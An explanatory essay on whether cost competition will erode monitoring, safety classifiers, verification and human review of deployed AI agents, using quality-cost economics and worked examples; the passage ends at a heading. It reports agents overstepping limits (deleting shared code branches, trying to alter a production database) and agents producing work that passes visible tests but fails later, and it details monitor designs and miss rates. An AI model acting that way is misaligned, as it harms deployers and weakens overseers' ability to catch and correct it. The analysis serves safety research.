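# Will cost competition erode the monitoring and verification of deployed AI agents?

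## What the checks on AI agents are and who pays for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, browsers or business software. Two companies usually share responsibility for an agent. The developer trains the underlying model and serves it to others, and the deployer uses the agent in its own business or product. Agents make mistakes, some damaging, so both companies pay for checks. A safety classifier is a small model that flags or blocks harmful inputs and outputs. A monitor is an automated system that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. In a verifier pass, a model, a test suite or a person checks whether finished work is correct. In human review, a person approves an action, reads an alert or signs off on a result.

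All of this takes computing power or staff time, and a customer comparing two agents on price sees little of it. Price competition may therefore lead firms to cut the checks. Whether it does depends partly on which firm pays for which check.

### One task, from request to delivery

Coding agents are the best-documented case. Suppose an engineer at a payroll company asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix an error in how the company's software calculates overtime. The payroll company is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer.

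The agent starts by reading source files and perhaps a web page about overtime law. Any of these could contain a prompt injection, instructions planted to hijack the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe on the developer's servers scans this material before it reaches the agent and attaches a warning if it looks like an attack. The agent then edits the overtime code. No classifier examines edits inside the project folder, because the engineer can review and reverse them later through the version history.

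Commands are riskier because they can delete data or send it outside the company. Claude Code used to ask the engineer to approve each one. In the newer "auto mode", a classifier decides in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, answers yes or no. Only the commands it flags go to a slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding. On Anthropic's internal traffic, the fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless commands, and the two stages together stopped 0.4%. But adding the second stage also reduced safety: on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone.

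OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer, and is checked when it tries to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and went unreviewed. The other 720 went to a separate reviewer agent, which refused seven.

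These checks on individual actions can miss a pattern that only the whole session reveals, so a monitor looks for such patterns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest public description of one. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text, the unit in which developers measure and bill usage). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an earlier system that read sessions only after they had ended.

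Both of those systems monitor OpenAI's own research and staff, though, so the payroll company gets no monitoring from them. Anthropic runs a pipeline that flags some customers' sessions for review, but a deployer that wants to know what its agents did across its own systems has to keep the logs, run the detection and pay people to read the alerts. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) work through those costs for a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. They add that even if the bank were willing to pay, it would not have all the records, because several companies each keep a part.

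The finished fix arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main code. In the verifier pass, the company runs its test suite and can also buy an automated review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel, tries to confirm what they find, and ranks the results by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. After Anthropic adopted the service, the share of its own pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service does not approve anything, and auto mode by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. An engineer makes the final decision, and the payroll company ships the new version to its clients.

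### Who pays

Developers mostly cover the cost of checking their agents' actions. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise and API customers may still pay. Under Anthropic's current documentation, classifier calls count toward their usage when their copy of Claude Code sends the calls separately, but not when Anthropic's server does the review as part of an ordinary model request. OpenAI's rate card lists safety reviews of Codex's actions as free to anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account, while code review is charged at the normal rate. OpenAI puts the cost of its internal monitoring at roughly a fifth of the computing being monitored, and a spokesperson said customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety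 monitoring*.

The deployer pays for verifier passes. One of Anthropic's reviews costs $15–25 on average. Anthropic reports that companies spend about $13 per developer per active day on Claude Code, or $150–250 a month, so ten reviews would cost about as much as one developer's use of Claude Code for a month. Customers can limit this cost by capping their monthly spending on reviews or confining reviews to chosen repositories (a project's store of code). The deployer also pays for human review, through salaries.

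Who pays for a check affects which firm is tempted to cut it. A developer that provides a check for free saves money on every token it trims from that check, while the customer's bill stays the same. If the developer charges for the check instead, it earns more when customers use it, so the deployer is the one tempted to economise.

### Prevention, appraisal and failure

Manufacturers have classified this kind of spending for decades. Joseph Juran's *Quality Control Handbook* of 1951 urged managers to count what poor quality was costing them, and in 1956 Armand Feigenbaum of General Electric divided the total into three parts. Prevention cost is money spent to avoid defects, such as on better design or training. Appraisal cost is money spent to find them, such as on inspection and testing. Failure cost is the loss a defect causes, which is internal if the firm catches the defect before delivery,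 as with a scrapped part, and external if the defect reaches the customer, as with a recall. Spending more on one part can reduce another, so a cost-minimising firm adds inspection only as long as the extra inspection saves more than it costs.

OpenAI divides its safeguards in nearly the same way, into alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; monitoring, which detects them; and security measures, which limit what a model can reach. Training a model to behave well is prevention. Monitors, safety classifiers, verifier passes and human review are appraisal. Security measures fit less neatly, because the firm pays for a sandbox in advance, as it does for prevention, but much of the benefit is that a failure does less damage.

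| Spending in the payroll example | Cost category | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to act within its instructions | Prevention | Developer |
| Classifier that reviews commands | Appraisal | Developer on most plans, sometimes the deployer |
| Logs, monitors and alert review on the company's own systems | Appraisal | Deployer |
| Tests and automated code review | Appraisal | Deployer |
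| Engineer's approval | Appraisal | Deployer |
| Redoing a fix that failed review | Internal failure | Deployer |
| Wrong pay for clients' staff | External failure | Deployer and its clients, at least at first |

An agent can do harm while it works, whereas a badly made hinge sits on the factory line until an inspector reaches it. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a production database. Inspecting the finished code would not have helped in either case. Agents therefore need checks before risky actions and again when the work is done, and a firm can spend less on one while the other looks as thorough as ever.

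### When less checking is erosion

Erosion here means a fall in checking that is not matched by a fall in the risk being checked for. It takes four forms.

The plainest form of erosion is removing a check. Claude Code has a mode that switches off permission prompts and nearly all safety checks, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in it. Users dislike interruptions, which is probably a bigger reason than price. The free classifier is partly an attempt to get these users to accept checks again.

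A firm can also check a smaller sample. Network-security teams with too much traffic learned to log, say, one packet in a thousand. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that deployers concentrate their monitoring where the stakes are highest. That would be a sensible way to sample, but they report that firms currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. A company that turns on code review for two repositories out of twenty may have chosen the two riskiest, or it may have reached its spending cap.

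The third form is a weaker checker. Trębacz and colleagues ran their reviewer on a model set to low reasoning effort, and say that more powerful models were better in tests at spotting risk and judging what the user wanted. They chose the cheaper setting from the beginning for cost and speed, so it is not erosion in itself. But it shows how easily a firm could weaken its checker further, and buyers may have no way to notice. OpenAI names the model behind its code review, but GitHub's *How model pricing works* says that GitHub automatically selects the model for its own review service and does not disclose which one it is.

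Last, a firm can run a monitor and keep logs but not read or act on the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. Something similar happens with approval prompts. Claude Code users accept 97% of them but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they can review carefully but have stopped doing so for the prompts.

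Less checking is not always erosion, because the agent may have become safer. In an invented example, an agent does something harmful in 100 of every 10,000 tasks and the checks catch 90% of these actions (the detection rate), so ten get through. A better-trained model then does harm in only 50 tasks. If the detection rate fell to 80%, ten harmful actions would still get through. If it fell to 60%, twenty would, and that is erosion even though the agent has improved. This comparison assumes that each failure does as much harm as before. If the deployer has meanwhile given the new model access to bank transfers, ten failures may be a much bigger risk than before.

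Better boundaries can also make checks unnecessary. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, advises companies to widen the sandbox slightly if they send too many routine actions to the reviewer, by adding specific folders or pre-approving exact commands. Pre-approving every command that begins with "python" would also reduce the number of reviews, but it would let through almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI doing this. A company couldn't tell from review volume alone which of the two changes had been made.

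Replacing people with software doesn't necessarily weaken a check, either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer guarding a live system, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a company can pay for human approval and get very little checking.

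Competition puts pressure on these checks by pushing prices down. When one seller cuts its price, its rivals have to follow or lose business. OpenAI, for example, charged half as many credits per token for its GPT-6 Sol model as for GPT-5.6 Sol. After such cuts, each task brings in less money, which leaves less to spend on anything the buyer does not see.

Observers disagree about how competition will affect these checks. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's monitoring effort looked genuine but said its robustness would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, The Next Web reported. One view is that competition will eliminate the checks, because firms that pay for them will lose customers to firms that don't. A second is that firms will keep them, because a serious failure costs more than the checks that would have caught it. A third is that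 the checks will remain, and buyers and regulators will be able to point to them, but the checks will become less thorough.

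## How much inspection a cost-minimising firm buys

People disagree about whether firms will keep checking AI agents partly because they disagree about whether a check saves the firm more than it costs. Manufacturers faced the same question about inspecting parts. Decades ago, quality specialists worked out an answer for a firm that cares only about its own costs, and that answer applies to AI agents with some changes.

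### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming set out the simplest model of how much to inspect in his book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory buys parts, a fraction p of which are defective. Inspecting a part costs k. If a defective part slips through, taking the finished product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs L. Skipping inspection therefore costs p × L per part on average, so inspection is cheaper when p is greater than k/L, the break-even rate.

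The factory should inspect either every part or none. If it inspects a fraction f of them, its average cost per part is f × k + (1 − f) × p × L. This cost changes linearly with f, so it is lowest at f = 0 or f = 1.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would break even if one in a hundred were bad. About 1.5 in 10,000 were bad, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on each set. In the other example, a department store spends $0.25 to check a transaction, and correcting an error later costs $500, so checking every transaction would break even if one in 2,000 contained an error. One in 1,000 does, so the store should check them all.

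SPC for Excel lists four assumptions behind the rule: the factory is deciding about a single kind of part; it tests the final product before shipping it; a defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does; and replacement parts are available. The calculation also assumes that inspection catches every defect and that the defect rate is stable. Deming (1975) warned in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that stability is not the natural state of a manufacturing process. A factory achieves it by finding and removing the causes of unusual variation one at a time.

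Sampling is better than inspecting everything or nothing when the defect rate is not stable. Suppose inspecting a part costs $1 and missing a bad one costs $100. Half of a factory's batches of 1,000 parts have a defect rate of 0.1% and the other half 5%, and the factory can't tell which are which without inspecting parts. Inspecting everything costs $1,000 a batch, and inspecting nothing costs $2,550 on average. If the factory inspects 100 parts, and the other 900 only when it finds a defect, it pays about $640 on average, because a sample from a bad batch nearly always contains a defect. If every batch came from the same stable process, the number of defects in the sample would not help predict the number in the remaining 900 parts.

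An agent's work may well resemble the mixed batches, since a model update or a new type of task can suddenly change its failure rate. A deployer could sensibly check a sample of tasks and switch to checking all of them when failures appear. But if the failure rate is steady and known, checking a random 5% of tasks is hard to justify on cost, because failures either cost enough to justify checking every task or don't justify checking any beyond the few needed to confirm that the rate hasn't changed.

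In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, compared the rule with several cases from manufacturing. Practice matched the rule in these cases, and inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. Deming wanted full inspection to last only until the process had improved enough to do without it. In several of the cases the process had still not improved enough after a long time, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. A handful of chosen cases can't show how often factories follow the rule, but they are a reason to doubt that better models will soon make checks on agents unnecessary.

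A firm can also underestimate p. Deming knew of a company that recorded fewer defects after eliminating eight of its ten inspectors, but the defective goods later came back with claims. A deployer could make the same mistake if it estimates its agent's failure rate from the failures its monitors report. When it cuts monitoring, the recorded failure rate falls, and the rule then seems to justify another cut.

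### Juran's optimum

A different model is associated with Joseph Juran, whose handbook urged managers to count the cost of poor quality. As Martin describes it in *The Quality Cost Conformance Model*, spending on prevention and appraisal rises as more of the output meets its specification, while the cost of failures falls. The total cost is U-shaped and lowest somewhere short of zero defects, so improving quality past that point raises it, as Quality America explains. In general, the minimum is where one more dollar of prevention and appraisal saves exactly one dollar of failure cost. Martin puts it where the two curves cross, which is correct only for curves of certain shapes.

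Under Deming's rule, a firm inspects everything or nothing, while under Juran's curve it stops partway. The two are compatible because Deming's rule concerns a single check and Juran's curve covers all the firm's spending on quality. Suppose a deployer applies the all-or-none rule to one possible check after another, starting with the best value for money. Each check it adopts leaves fewer failures for the next one to find. Eventually the next check would cost more than it saves, so the deployer stops, even though some failures still get through.

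Deming and Philip Crosby, the author of *Quality Is Free*, thought that calculating this optimum was a waste of time. According to Martin, their main complaint was that firms underestimate or ignore the cost of lost customers. If lost sales are included, failure costs might be so large that the curves never cross. Deming thought nobody could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost as a result. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or would still be studying it.

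The curves can also move. Quality Digest's *Quality Management* reports that in the early 1980s Bruce Hoadley of Bell Laboratories and others found many cases where changing the production process shifted the optimum dramatically. Agents change faster than most production lines. A better-trained model lowers p and a cheaper monitor lowers k, so a deployer that calculated its optimum last year should probably recalculate it.

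### Extending the rule to agents

In Deming's rule, L is the cost of a repair inside the factory, since the final test stops bad products from leaving. An agent's failure may reach a customer. The firm that decided how much to check may then bear only part of the loss, but it may also lose future business. And the checks are imperfect. With these changes, a check pays for itself if

k < p × d × (bL + vR)

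Here k is the cost of checking one task, p is the share of tasks in which the agent causes a failure, and d is the detection rate. L is the loss from a failure, and b is the borne share, the part of that loss that falls on the firm that chose how much to check. R is the future profit the firm loses if customers learn of the failure, and v is the chance that they do. The formula reduces to Deming's rule if the check catches every failure, the firm bears the whole loss, and its future business is unaffected. The formula treats a caught failure as costless, so strictly L should be the loss minus the cost of redoing the work.

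Suppose the payroll company now lets an agent correct its clients' records. The check costs 20% as much as the computing it covers, in line with OpenAI's estimate for its internal monitoring. The other figures here are invented. Each task uses $1.50 of computing, so the check costs $0.30. The agent makes a harmful mistake in two tasks out of 1,000, and the check catches 70% of them. A mistake that gets through causes a loss of $300, and the company bears half. Clients learn of half of these mistakes, and each discovery costs the company $200 in future profit because some clients leave.

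Each mistake that gets through therefore costs the company $150 directly and an average of $100 in future profit, for a total of $250. The check stops 1.4 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, so it is worth $0.35 a task. It costs $0.30, so the company keeps it. Then a price war halves the profit the company can expect from each client. R falls to $100, the check is worth only $0.28 a task, and the company drops it. If the check had cost 1% of the computing cost, or $0.015 a task, the company would have kept it both before and after the price war.

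| Future profit lost when clients learn of a failure (R) | Worth of the check per task | Decision if it costs $0.30 | Decision if it costs $0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.35 | Keep | Keep |
| $100 | $0.28 | Drop | Keep |
| $0 | $0.21 | Drop | Keep |

The last row shows what happens if the company has no future profit to lose. The company would get the same result if it left R out of the calculation because its accountants couldn't measure it, which was Deming's worry. It would then drop the $0.30 check even without a price war.

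Dropping the check after the price war saves the company $0.02 a task but leaves the clients and their staff, who bear the other half of the direct losses, $0.21 a task worse off. This is erosion in the sense used earlier, because the agent is no safer than before.

The price war removes the check from only some tasks. Before it, the check paid for itself on any task with a failure rate above about 0.17%. Afterwards the threshold is about 0.21%, so the firm stops checking the agent, whose rate is 0.2%. A riskier task, such as changing the bank account that receives someone's salary, would keep its check, while a safer task would never have had one. I chose the numbers to put the agent near the threshold, and many real tasks will be far from it.

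False alarms add to the cost of a check. If this check wrongly stopped one harmless task in 100, and each stoppage took $5 of an employee's time to sort out, false alarms would cost $0.05 a task. That would cancel the whole gain from the check even before the price war. This is a realistic problem, since the fast filter in Claude Code, used alone, stopped 8.5% of harmless commands.

A second check would also have fewer mistakes to catch, because only 0.6 per 1,000 tasks get past the first. Another $0.30 check that caught 70% of those would be worth about $0.11 a task before the price war, so the company wouldn't buy it.

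### Thin margins and lost future profit

The formula doesn't include the price the company charges for a task, so thin margins do not by themselves make a check unprofitable. If the company earns only one cent a task but the check saves it five cents more than the check costs, dropping the check turns that profit into a loss. Competition matters when it changes a term in the formula, most likely R.

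Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model a market in which buyers cannot see before they buy whether a product is better than some minimum quality, and courts don't enforce promises about quality. If a firm cheats, every buyer knows by the next period and stops buying from it. Losing these customers doesn't deter the firm when competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because it would have earned nothing on future sales. It therefore always cheats. To keep it honest, the price has to include a premium large enough that the future profit is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" paid by consumers.

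How large the premium must be is the subject of Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. The 1980 working version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a simple formula:

price = cost of the good product + r × (cost of the good product − cost of the minimum product)

For the payroll company, a checked task costs $1.80 and an unchecked one $1.50. If it skips the check, it gains $0.30 a task for one month, until its clients find out and leave. If it stays honest, it keeps earning its margin, m, on each task every month. Those future margins are worth m/r today, where r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to find out, in this case a month. Honesty pays if m/r is at least $0.30. At an interest rate of 1% a month, a margin of 0.3 cents a task is enough.

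Such a thin margin suggests that firms could keep the checks even under fierce competition, provided customers quickly find out when the checks are skipped. Shapiro shows that the premium grows when buyers purchase rarely, take longer to detect poor quality, or may not detect it at all. If the payroll company's clients had only a 2% chance each month of discovering that it had skipped the checks, the margin would have to be 15 cents a task. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would have to be $3, more than the task itself costs.

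Short horizons have a similar effect to low margins. In the worked example, the $200 of future profit might be $10 a month for 20 months, ignoring interest. A price war that cuts the monthly profit to $5 reduces R to $100, and so does an expectation that the company will close or leave the market in ten months. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows a firm's last period of business, no premium is high enough to prevent cheating. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no future sales to lose. Buyers expect this and won't pay for quality then, so the firm has nothing to lose in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If buyers know only that the firm will close someday, a premium can still work.

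A firm near insolvency has a short horizon too, and it cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, which lowers b. It may also lack the cash for an inspection that would pay for itself later.

Competition over speed can also raise k. Deming noted that managers sometimes start making a product without waiting for tests, to start selling before a rival does. If a check delays an agent's work or a product launch, k includes the cost of the delay as well as the cost of computing. In a race, the delay could easily cost more than the computing.

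Some firms have more to lose than their current profits suggest. In Klein and Leffler's model, the premium attracts new firms, which compete by spending on things that would be worthless if their customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. This spending uses up the extra profit but acts as collateral, because a firm that cheats loses the value of what it bought. Specialised production equipment can also serve as collateral. A developer that has spent heavily on training models and building a name probably has much more collateral of this kind than a small company that resells someone else's agent. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating can't come back under a new name, which may be optimistic for a small reseller.

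### Where the argument fails

The argument about reputation is weakest when customers cannot judge quality even after buying. Shapiro gives the example of safety features, and checks on agents have the same problem. The payroll company's clients see results, and nearly all of those are fine with or without the check. Over 1,000 tasks, the unchecked agent has about a 14% chance of making no harmful mistakes, while the checked agent has about a 12% chance of letting two or more through. A client with many thousands of tasks could eventually tell the difference if it noticed every mistake, but a small client would mostly be guessing. Some failures may never be traced to the missing check, such as a security hole in an agent's code that an attacker finds two years later. In such cases v is close to zero and R hardly matters, however profitable the firm is.

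Even when customers do find out, they find out late. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag. If sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower level than they would provide to fully informed buyers.

Klein and Leffler's basic model also needs buyers who know what good quality costs to produce and refuse any price too low to be credible. They acknowledge that real buyers usually don't know this, and that a high price may only mean that a firm is inefficient. Production costs are particularly hard for buyers of AI agents to judge, because computing costs change quickly. When one agent costs half as much as another, its developer may have found a cheaper way to run the model or may have cut the checks, and buyers can't tell which from the price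 alone.

Some of these gaps can be filled without repeat business. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* shows that a good profit margin can keep a firm honest even in a single round of sales, if some customers can recognise quality or all customers sometimes spot flaws. A legal penalty for fraud can also help, even one too small to make fraud unprofitable by itself. Similarly, in the worked example, if the payroll company bore 55% of the direct losses instead of 50%, the check would be worth just over $0.30 after the price war, and the company would keep it. If it bore 72%, it would keep the check even with no future profit to lose.

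The formula also depends on accurate estimates, and p is hard to estimate when failures are rare. At two failures per 1,000 tasks, a deployer would have to examine about 8,000 tasks to find 16 failures, and its estimate of p would still have a standard error of about 25%. An error of that size is more than enough to reverse the decision in the worked example. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the deployer has examined that many tasks.

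## The view that competition will strip out the checks

If an agent does a job for a few cents and a person needs an hour to check that it was done properly, a firm under price pressure will be tempted to skip the check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this temptation across the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and conclude that firms left to themselves will deploy large numbers of agents whose work nobody has verified.

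### Two cost curves

In the model, the cost of automating a task is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost.

The cost of verifying a task is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the result to show whether the work was right, and divided by the expert's experience. That delay ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. The whole delay counts because whoever signs off on the work remains responsible for it until the result is known. At the payroll company, a test can show within seconds that an overtime fix produces the right number, but a misreading of tax law might emerge only in an audit two years later. More computing power does not make the audit happen sooner. An experienced person can often predict the outcome, but charges more. If an expert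 with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

A firm gives a task to an agent when automating it costs less than a worker's wage, and verifies the result when its verification budget allows. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow because cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating, and because automating entry-level work leaves fewer junior workers learning to become expert verifiers. They cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers. That is evidence about hiring, and any shortage of verifiers would appear only years later.

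### How much verification a firm buys

What a firm spends on verification depends on the "priced liability wedge", the amount that an unverified failure costs the firm itself through damages, insurance, penalties or lost reputation. The wedge plays the same role as bL + vR in the earlier formula for a single check. The firm chooses its verification budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × N

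C(B) is the spending on verification, ℓ is the wedge, and N is the amount of work the agents do. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow human intent, so 1 − τ is roughly their failure rate. The share of work that the firm verifies is s(B). A bigger budget raises the first term and lowers the second, which is the firm's expected loss from unverified work. The total is lowest where

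C′(B) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × N × s′(B)

The left side is the cost of a little more verification, and the right side is the loss it prevents. The firm therefore spends more on verification when the wedge is larger or its agents do more work, and less when the agents are better aligned.

To illustrate how these effects differ, suppose the payroll company's agents do 100,000 tasks a month and cause 200 failures, and each failure that gets through costs the company $250. Suppose also that every $10,000 it spends on verification cuts the share of work left unverified by 63%.

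| Situation | Best monthly spending on verification | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $16,100 | 40 |
| Company's loss per failure falls to $125 | $9,200 | 80 |
| Company's loss per failure falls to $50 | $0 | 200 |
| Agents do twice as many tasks | $23,000 | 40 |
| Agents fail half as often | $9,200 | 40 |

The company cuts its spending on verification by the same amount whether its loss per failure halves or its agents fail half as often. Only the first cut is erosion, because it lets twice as many failures through. Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification falls to the feasible minimum as the wedge nears zero. In this example, verification reaches that minimum sooner, while a failure still costs the company $50.

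In the model, a firm has reason to verify a larger share of its work as the amount of work grows, because verifying a given share costs the same however much work there is. That assumption is roughly true of a test suite, which engineers write once and can run cheaply. It is false for a monitor like OpenAI's, because twice as many tasks cost twice as much to monitor. Growth therefore gives a firm that uses such a monitor no reason to monitor a larger share.

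The simplified problem also leaves out revenue. In the authors' full version, a firm's output depends on how much of its agents' work it verifies, so a firm could have a reason to verify even when the wedge is zero. That reason disappears if buyers pay the same for unverified work. The authors expect this to happen often, because agents can produce work that passes every visible test but fails later, which they call "counterfeit utility". The collapse therefore requires both a wedge near zero and customers who cannot recognise verified work.

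Even a firm that bears part of the loss will spend less on verification than would be best for society, because the work also produces tools, precedents and knowledge that benefit other firms, and it earns nothing from that benefit.

### The race to lower safety

A developer might cut safety even if it would prefer that everyone kept it. Catalini and colleagues make this argument about two rival economies and also apply it to competing AI labs. Each side's payoff is

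its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability

where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, each side gains by cutting it, whatever the other side does. For deployed agents, "capability" could stand for sales, and the drag would be the computing and delay that checks add.

The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. But its formula leaves out the harm that unsafe systems cause. Without that harm, the game is a dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning each side cares more about its rival's capability than about its own. If ψ is smaller, both sides do better when both race.

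Adding the harm restores the dilemma at lower levels of rivalry. Suppose a side has a capability of 10 if it cuts safety and 8 if it keeps it, ψ is 0.5, and each side that cuts safety does expected harm of 1.5 to itself and 1.5 to its rival. One side's payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cut safety | 4.5 | 2 |

Each side does better by 0.5 if it cuts safety, whatever its rival does, because cutting adds 2 to its capability and it suffers only 1.5 of the harm. Both sides therefore cut and get 2 each, although they could have had 4. If the side that cut suffered 2.5 of the harm, keeping safety would be better whatever the rival did. The outcome of the race, like the firm's verification budget, depends on how much of the harm falls on whoever causes it.

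The game also has only one round. If rivals compete repeatedly and can see what each other is doing, each can maintain safety as long as the other does.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

People who expect a race can point to two developers that have written their rivals' behaviour into their safety policies. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

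OpenAI has since published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI will continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 clause allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements under certain conditions but did not itself lower them. OpenAI's later spending on internal monitoring is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom.

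Anthropic gave up a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment was in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that approach. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

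The company was open about the role of competition. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company statement quoted by Firstpost cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

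Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current in early December 2026, according to the company's policy page. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes some checks, such as keeping the safety classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the original ones.

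Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation in the race argument, where rivals are close behind and careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

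These promises may soon matter. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

That same month, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. If cutting safety were always the best response to competition, a company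 would not do this and investors would not reward it, although a share price can rise for many reasons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but says a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and it applies to practices that recruits can see. A job candidate can hear about a paused release but probably won't hear that a monitor now runs on a weaker model.

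These policies mainly concern catastrophic risks from training and releasing powerful models. They are good evidence that developers watch their rivals when deciding how cautious to be, but much weaker evidence about the everyday checks on deployed agents, such as one that runs payroll.

### Competition from open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer then cannot monitor the agent's actions, and a safety classifier runs only if the deployer installs one. In the earlier example, a task cost $1.80 with a check and $1.50 without. A reseller that ran an open model and skipped the check could charge a sixth less than a rival that ran it and had the same computing costs. A developer that includes checks in the price of its own model would have to match that price or persuade customers that the checks were worth the difference.

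Catalini and colleagues nevertheless favour openness. They argue that outside researchers can test an open model's safety, and that people using it in many different settings will discover failures that one company would miss. In their view, closed models offer limited protection because determined attackers can already get around the safeguards. They accept that openness may make the worst misuse worse. They say that whether it reduces harm overall is an empirical question, though they expect that it does.

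Their argument is mostly about finding a model's weaknesses, which is only part of checking an agent. Outside researchers may discover that a model falls for a certain prompt injection, but they will not read the payroll company's alerts. Open weights do let a deployer inspect the model's internal activity itself, as OpenAI does with detectors on its own models. But the deployer has to pay for that work, and one with little to lose from failures probably won't.

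### Which assumption carries the most weight

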